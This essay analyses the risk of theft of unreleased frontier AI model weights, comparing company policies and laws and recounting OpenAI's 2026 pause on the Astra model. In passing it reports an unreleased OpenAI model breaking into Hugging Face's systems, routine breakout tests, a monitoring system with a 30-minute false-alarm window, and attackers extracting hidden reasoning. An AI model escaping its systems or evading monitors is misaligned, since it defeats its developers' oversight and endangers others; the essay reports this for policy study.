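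The shortage matters much more for some uses than for others. AISI paid about $85 for each 100-million-token attempt by Opus 4.6 at one of its simulated networks. At five times the price, an attempt by Mythos Preview would cost around $400. This is only a rough guide, because a thief would pay for chips rather than the developer's prices, but almost any government could afford thousands of attempts. Running thousands of copies as AI researchers day and night would require a large data centre, plus more chips for their experiments. Delaney and Acharya worry that China could provide these, because it has a better energy supply and is willing to build quickly.

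AI research is where a stolen copy might bring a lasting advantage. Suppose a developer has the model for eight months before open models match it. Anthropic's assumptions imply that Mythos Preview makes research about 30% faster, which would add 2.4 months of progress in that time. At Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 75%, it would add six.

Both estimates compare having the model with having no AI help. The thief could already use open models only some months behind, so the stolen copy would add less than the estimates suggest, and possibly far less. Anthropic's informal survey of 18 staff is another reason to doubt a large gain, since only one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher. The argument that theft compounds from one generation to the next will become stronger if models start to do most of the research, but the evidence for Mythos Preview does not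 support a dramatic advantage.

### Stealing the method

A thief might gain more from the research behind a model than from its weights, because a better training method can improve every model its new owner builds, while the weights keep only the ability they had when stolen. In a separate report, RAND counts algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems) among the most strategically valuable assets in the field. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

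For example, someone who stole o1, one of the first reasoning models, in September 2024 would have had an outstanding model for a few months. By early 2025, competitors who had worked out how to train such models without stealing o1 were selling their own and could continue improving them.

Banerjee argues that a thief would learn little about research from stolen weights, because they do not include the secret techniques used to make them. He adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of those secrets too. He also suggests that another state might pay more than $100 million for a set of weights, but he doubts they would be worth much. A buyer might reasonably prefer to wait six months for a free model.

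Weights can still be used immediately. Using a method takes skilled people, data, chips and a new training run, and all that may take longer than the lead lasts. Someone who wants to attack software this month would gain much more from the weights, but a country trying to lead in AI over the next five years should value the method more.

### When a few checkpoints hold most of the gain

The concentration claim best fits the period before GPT-4's launch. Few companies could attempt such a large training run, and OpenAI waited seven months to release the model after finishing pretraining in August 2022. No public model was close to it, and its ECI score was about 13 points above GPT-3.5's. According to Epoch AI, the first Chinese model to beat it appeared in May 2024. A capable thief in August 2022 could therefore have held a model better than any from China for up to 21 months, less the time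 needed for post-training. However, two-thirds of those 21 months came after the launch.

A thief had much less to gain in mid-2026. Several companies were close together, the record changed hands about every seven weeks, and most launches improved on it by only about two points. An unreleased checkpoint would usually have given a thief a modest lead over public models for a few weeks or months, and stealing the best model already on sale would have been nearly as useful. Mythos Preview was an exception in hacking but not in overall ability.

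Longer waits before release could bring back the earlier conditions. If the fast developer held each model for six months instead of two, it would have one and a half unreleased models on average, and half of a thief's lead over open models would come before release. The lead might also last longer, because open-weight developers cannot learn from an unreleased model's answers. Anthropic's decision on 30 November to pause the release of advanced models lengthens the wait, and its unreleased checkpoints become more valuable as it finishes more capable models during the pause.

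## How models are protected before release

A model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, but AI companies used to tie their safety rules to a model's launch. By late 2026, the main company policies and laws all covered unreleased models to some extent. The strictest protections still tend to begin only after a company decides that a model is dangerous, when its weights could already have been stolen.

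### The case for starting before launch

In January 2025, when METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, many companies' safety policies centred on testing models before launch. Such tests work for products like cars, which mainly endanger their buyers, but they do little about a thief who copies the weights, an employee who secretly misuses the model, or a model that misbehaves during training.

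Theft is also harder to rule out once a model exists. A company can end the risk from a model's use by taking it off the market or stopping its staff from using it, but the weights can still be stolen, even if training stops. The company could delete them, but it would lose a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. METR therefore wants companies to secure their existing weights before they build anything more powerful, and to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use at the latest. It compares AI companies to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which need strong security long before anyone uses the results.

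METR also wants more openness about unreleased models, which is harder to combine with security. It accepts that secrecy gives some protection, because thieves are less likely to target a model that nobody has heard of. As a compromise, it proposes that companies publish their rules for handling such models and disclose dangerous capabilities, though not necessarily right away.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research, that governance of the internal deployment of the most advanced AI systems "appears absent". The report is mainly about models that secretly pursue their own goals and companies that gather power unnoticed, rather than model theft. But if rules begin only at launch, a company can also decide who has access to a model's weights before then.

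The same report examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, a regulator could interpret "deploy" to include more than a public release, and some definitions explicitly covered internal use. "Absent" therefore understates how far the law could apply, although much depended on interpretation. Stix and colleagues recommended that companies give staff access to an advanced model according to need, and write a system card before internal use instead of waiting for launch. They also admitted that outsiders knew very little about how companies used their models internally, so some rules may have existed without being public.

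### What triggers protection

Companies and lawmakers have since filled part of the gap. The table compares five sets of rules: the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as of September 2025, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025.

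OpenAI's framework has two danger levels. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and a Critical model creates a new kind of risk.

| Rules | Security of the weights | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least the current controls; stronger ones are a recommendation to the whole industry | Published analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model is significantly riskier | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable |
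| OpenAI | Controls during development for High models; a halt at Critical until stricter standards exist | Safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale use of models with High hacking skills | Safeguards against misuse before launch of High models |
| Google DeepMind | A recommended security level for each capability threshold | Safety review before large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research | Safety review for models that reach a threshold |
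| EU code | Throughout the model's life, unless anyone can download a more capable model | The same security duty | Report to the EU's AI Office |
| SB 53 | Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights | Regular summaries of risk assessments, sent to the state | Published transparency report |

In its policy, Anthropic advises AI developers to have security roughly at RAND's level SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. At that level, even well-staffed and well-funded attackers should be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following this advice unilaterally. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current set, ASL-3, and to fund ambitious research into better security.

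The one important exception applies if Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then promises to delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it applies when a stolen checkpoint would be most valuable.

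Anthropic keeps a public log of earlier plans, including a 2024 description of the controls it intended for ASL-3 (Anthropic, 2026). More than one person would have to approve access to the weights, and access would be temporary. Fake weights would be used as bait for intruders, and specialists would regularly search the offices for listening devices. The description was not binding, but it shows what protecting weights involves in practice.

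In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats ASL-3 covers. It reasoned that the weapons risk comes from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) than through theft. This reasoning makes sense for a model on sale but fits an unreleased model much less well, because outsiders cannot jailbreak a model they cannot reach, and insiders are among the few people who can reach it. Anthropic's current plans partly address this problem. For models that could automate AI research, it intends to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff.

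The 30-day disclosure period starts when Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, not when staff first use it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before describing it publicly. Under the July text, that would have been a breach only if the company had decided this in the first twelve days.

OpenAI's framework covers models the company plans to sell and internal-only agents that substantially advance the frontier. The company can also include an unfinished checkpoint if it forecasts a severe risk during development. As written, this framework comes closest to protecting weights from the moment they become dangerous.

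The legal duties vary in the same way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU code, lists protections specifically for unreleased weights, such as encryption, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. But the risk assessments it describes apply to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, when a model might get around human oversight.

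SB 53's public reporting also starts at launch. AI Futures Notes explains that a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a transparency report before it releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer sends summaries on internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public does not see them.

Tying security to capability is difficult because a company learns most about a model's capabilities by testing it after the weights exist. OpenAI tries to address this by promising to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold. That depends on forecasting individual skills, which is hard, and hacking ability can emerge late in development, as it apparently did with Mythos Preview. A company could instead base its security on the size of the training run, so that the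 protection was ready before the weights were, but it would then spend a lot of money guarding some models that turned out to be ordinary.

### The pause on Astra

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of internal tests showed significant advances in programming and hacking in the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. On the night of 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. The next day it announced stricter controls, including stronger protection and encryption for the weights, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

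OpenAI added its strongest protection for Astra's weights about a month before launch, when the model was already good enough to cause alarm. The weights presumably had some protection before then, since the framework requires security controls for High models and OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Its framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified security standards for that level. A critical blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the framework still lacked a response to Critical capabilities. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but a model reached it before the update was finished. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August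 that the rewrite was still in progress, and on 1 September OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Under a strict reading, the framework required a complete stop, but OpenAI let work continue wherever it met the new controls. This is defensible because the new controls could count as the missing standard and OpenAI had not yet reached a firm conclusion about Astra. However, OpenAI already had the model and was writing the standard while applying it.

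No law seems to have required the announcement. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The new rules delayed some work and required extra computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of workloads were still paused on 18 August. The company had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its new monitoring system uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it watches. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

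OpenAI made these changes partly because in July another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was therefore trying to stop its models from escaping as well as to stop people from stealing their weights. Keeping a computing cluster off the internet makes both harder, but reading a model's chain of thought does little to stop an employee from copying the weights.

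OpenAI has tightened the rules further since September. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it was still working on a framework for this. By 18 November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also considered training frontier models without live internet access to be responsible, and regularly had its strongest models try to break out of the research systems.

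The review before internal use comes closer to what METR had asked for, since it applies whether or not the company plans to sell the model. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements also slow down releases. Better security before launch can therefore lengthen the period in which the company has to keep the secret weights safe.

### Leaks and intrusions on the public record

In March 2026, a leak revealed Claude Mythos before Anthropic had announced it. The leak exposed information about the model but not its weights, so it did not let anyone run Mythos. A potential thief would still have learned that Anthropic had a model worth stealing.

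The evidence about OpenAI is more worrying. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had been warning about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. They thought outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could also see the technical details behind many of its projects. This exposes methods more than weights, but methods may be more useful to a country that wants to build its own models.

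On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced charges against a former OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing says he also used an AI tool for employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He reportedly dealt often with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to hire him for a planned AI business there. The charges concern a recording device rather than a copied model, but if they are true, the threat came from an insider, a type of attacker that Anthropic had partly excluded from ASL-3.

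An OpenAI spokesperson said the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. In August, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the matter. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, blamed competition for the earlier weakness, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

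None of these incidents was a theft of weights from an unreleased frontier model. That is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because the public might well never hear of one. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice the theft. In August 2026, OpenAI was still improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs. A government that had stolen a model would want to use it secretly, and a company that discovered the theft would have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

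Under California's SB 53 as signed, a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and developers report such incidents to the state rather than to the public. A developer could therefore keep a theft secret without breaking this rule if it had not yet hurt anyone.

How much silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. If *p* is the probability of a theft before considering the silence, and *q* is the chance that a theft would have become public by now, the probability after hearing nothing is

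$$\frac{p\,(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

Suppose the initial probability of theft is 10%. The absence of public reports lowers it to about 1% if nine in ten thefts would become public, but only to about 8% if one in five would. Nobody knows the true value of *q*, the share of thefts that would become public, but the second case seems closer to the truth because both thieves and victims tend to keep thefts secret.

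### Whether early release would help

A company could avoid having valuable secret checkpoints by releasing each model as soon as it is ready. This would nearly close the gap between its internal and public models.

Releasing a model early would not make its weights safer from theft. A thief would still gain most of the same lead over downloadable models, and would still want a copy without safeguards or monitoring. Early release may make theft easier, since serving millions of customers requires copies of the weights on many more machines.

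Early release also gives others a legal or at least cheaper way to copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the copy can learn advanced skills without the original's safeguards, and that training on harmless programming answers may also improve a model's hacking ability. A model's hidden reasoning is especially useful for distillation. In OpenAI's own tests, attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards, but 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra's. If the result holds outside the company, a few months of work on safeguards stopped most of this kind of extraction, though rivals can still train on the answers that customers see.

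The faster open-weight developers catch up, the sooner stolen weights become worthless, which weakens the incentive to steal them. But catching up also gives more people the same capability, and the original developer can't control how they use it. Wider access is mostly a benefit for ordinary programming skills, but it might do more harm than a single theft would if the model can write working attacks on widely used software.

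AI Futures Notes considers the opposite policy, in which a company holds its models back and lets defenders use them first. It suggests that this might be the best way to limit catastrophic misuse in the near or medium term, but that it would take great discipline and a lot of money. The policy would also fail if someone stole the held-back model.

The post argues that SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act may lead companies to release models later while continuing to use them internally, because all three impose some duties as a condition of public release. It suggests, though far from confidently, that such laws could do more harm than good. This concern is most serious for duties that a company can postpone by not launching. A duty to secure unreleased weights avoids the problem because it applies even if the company keeps the model secret.

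Early release also can't help with a model that is too dangerous to release. AI Futures Notes suggests that such a model might also be too dangerous to train, partly because someone could steal it or it could escape. The same reasoning applies to less dangerous models that a company would release only with safeguards. The company needs to be able to protect the weights before it starts training.
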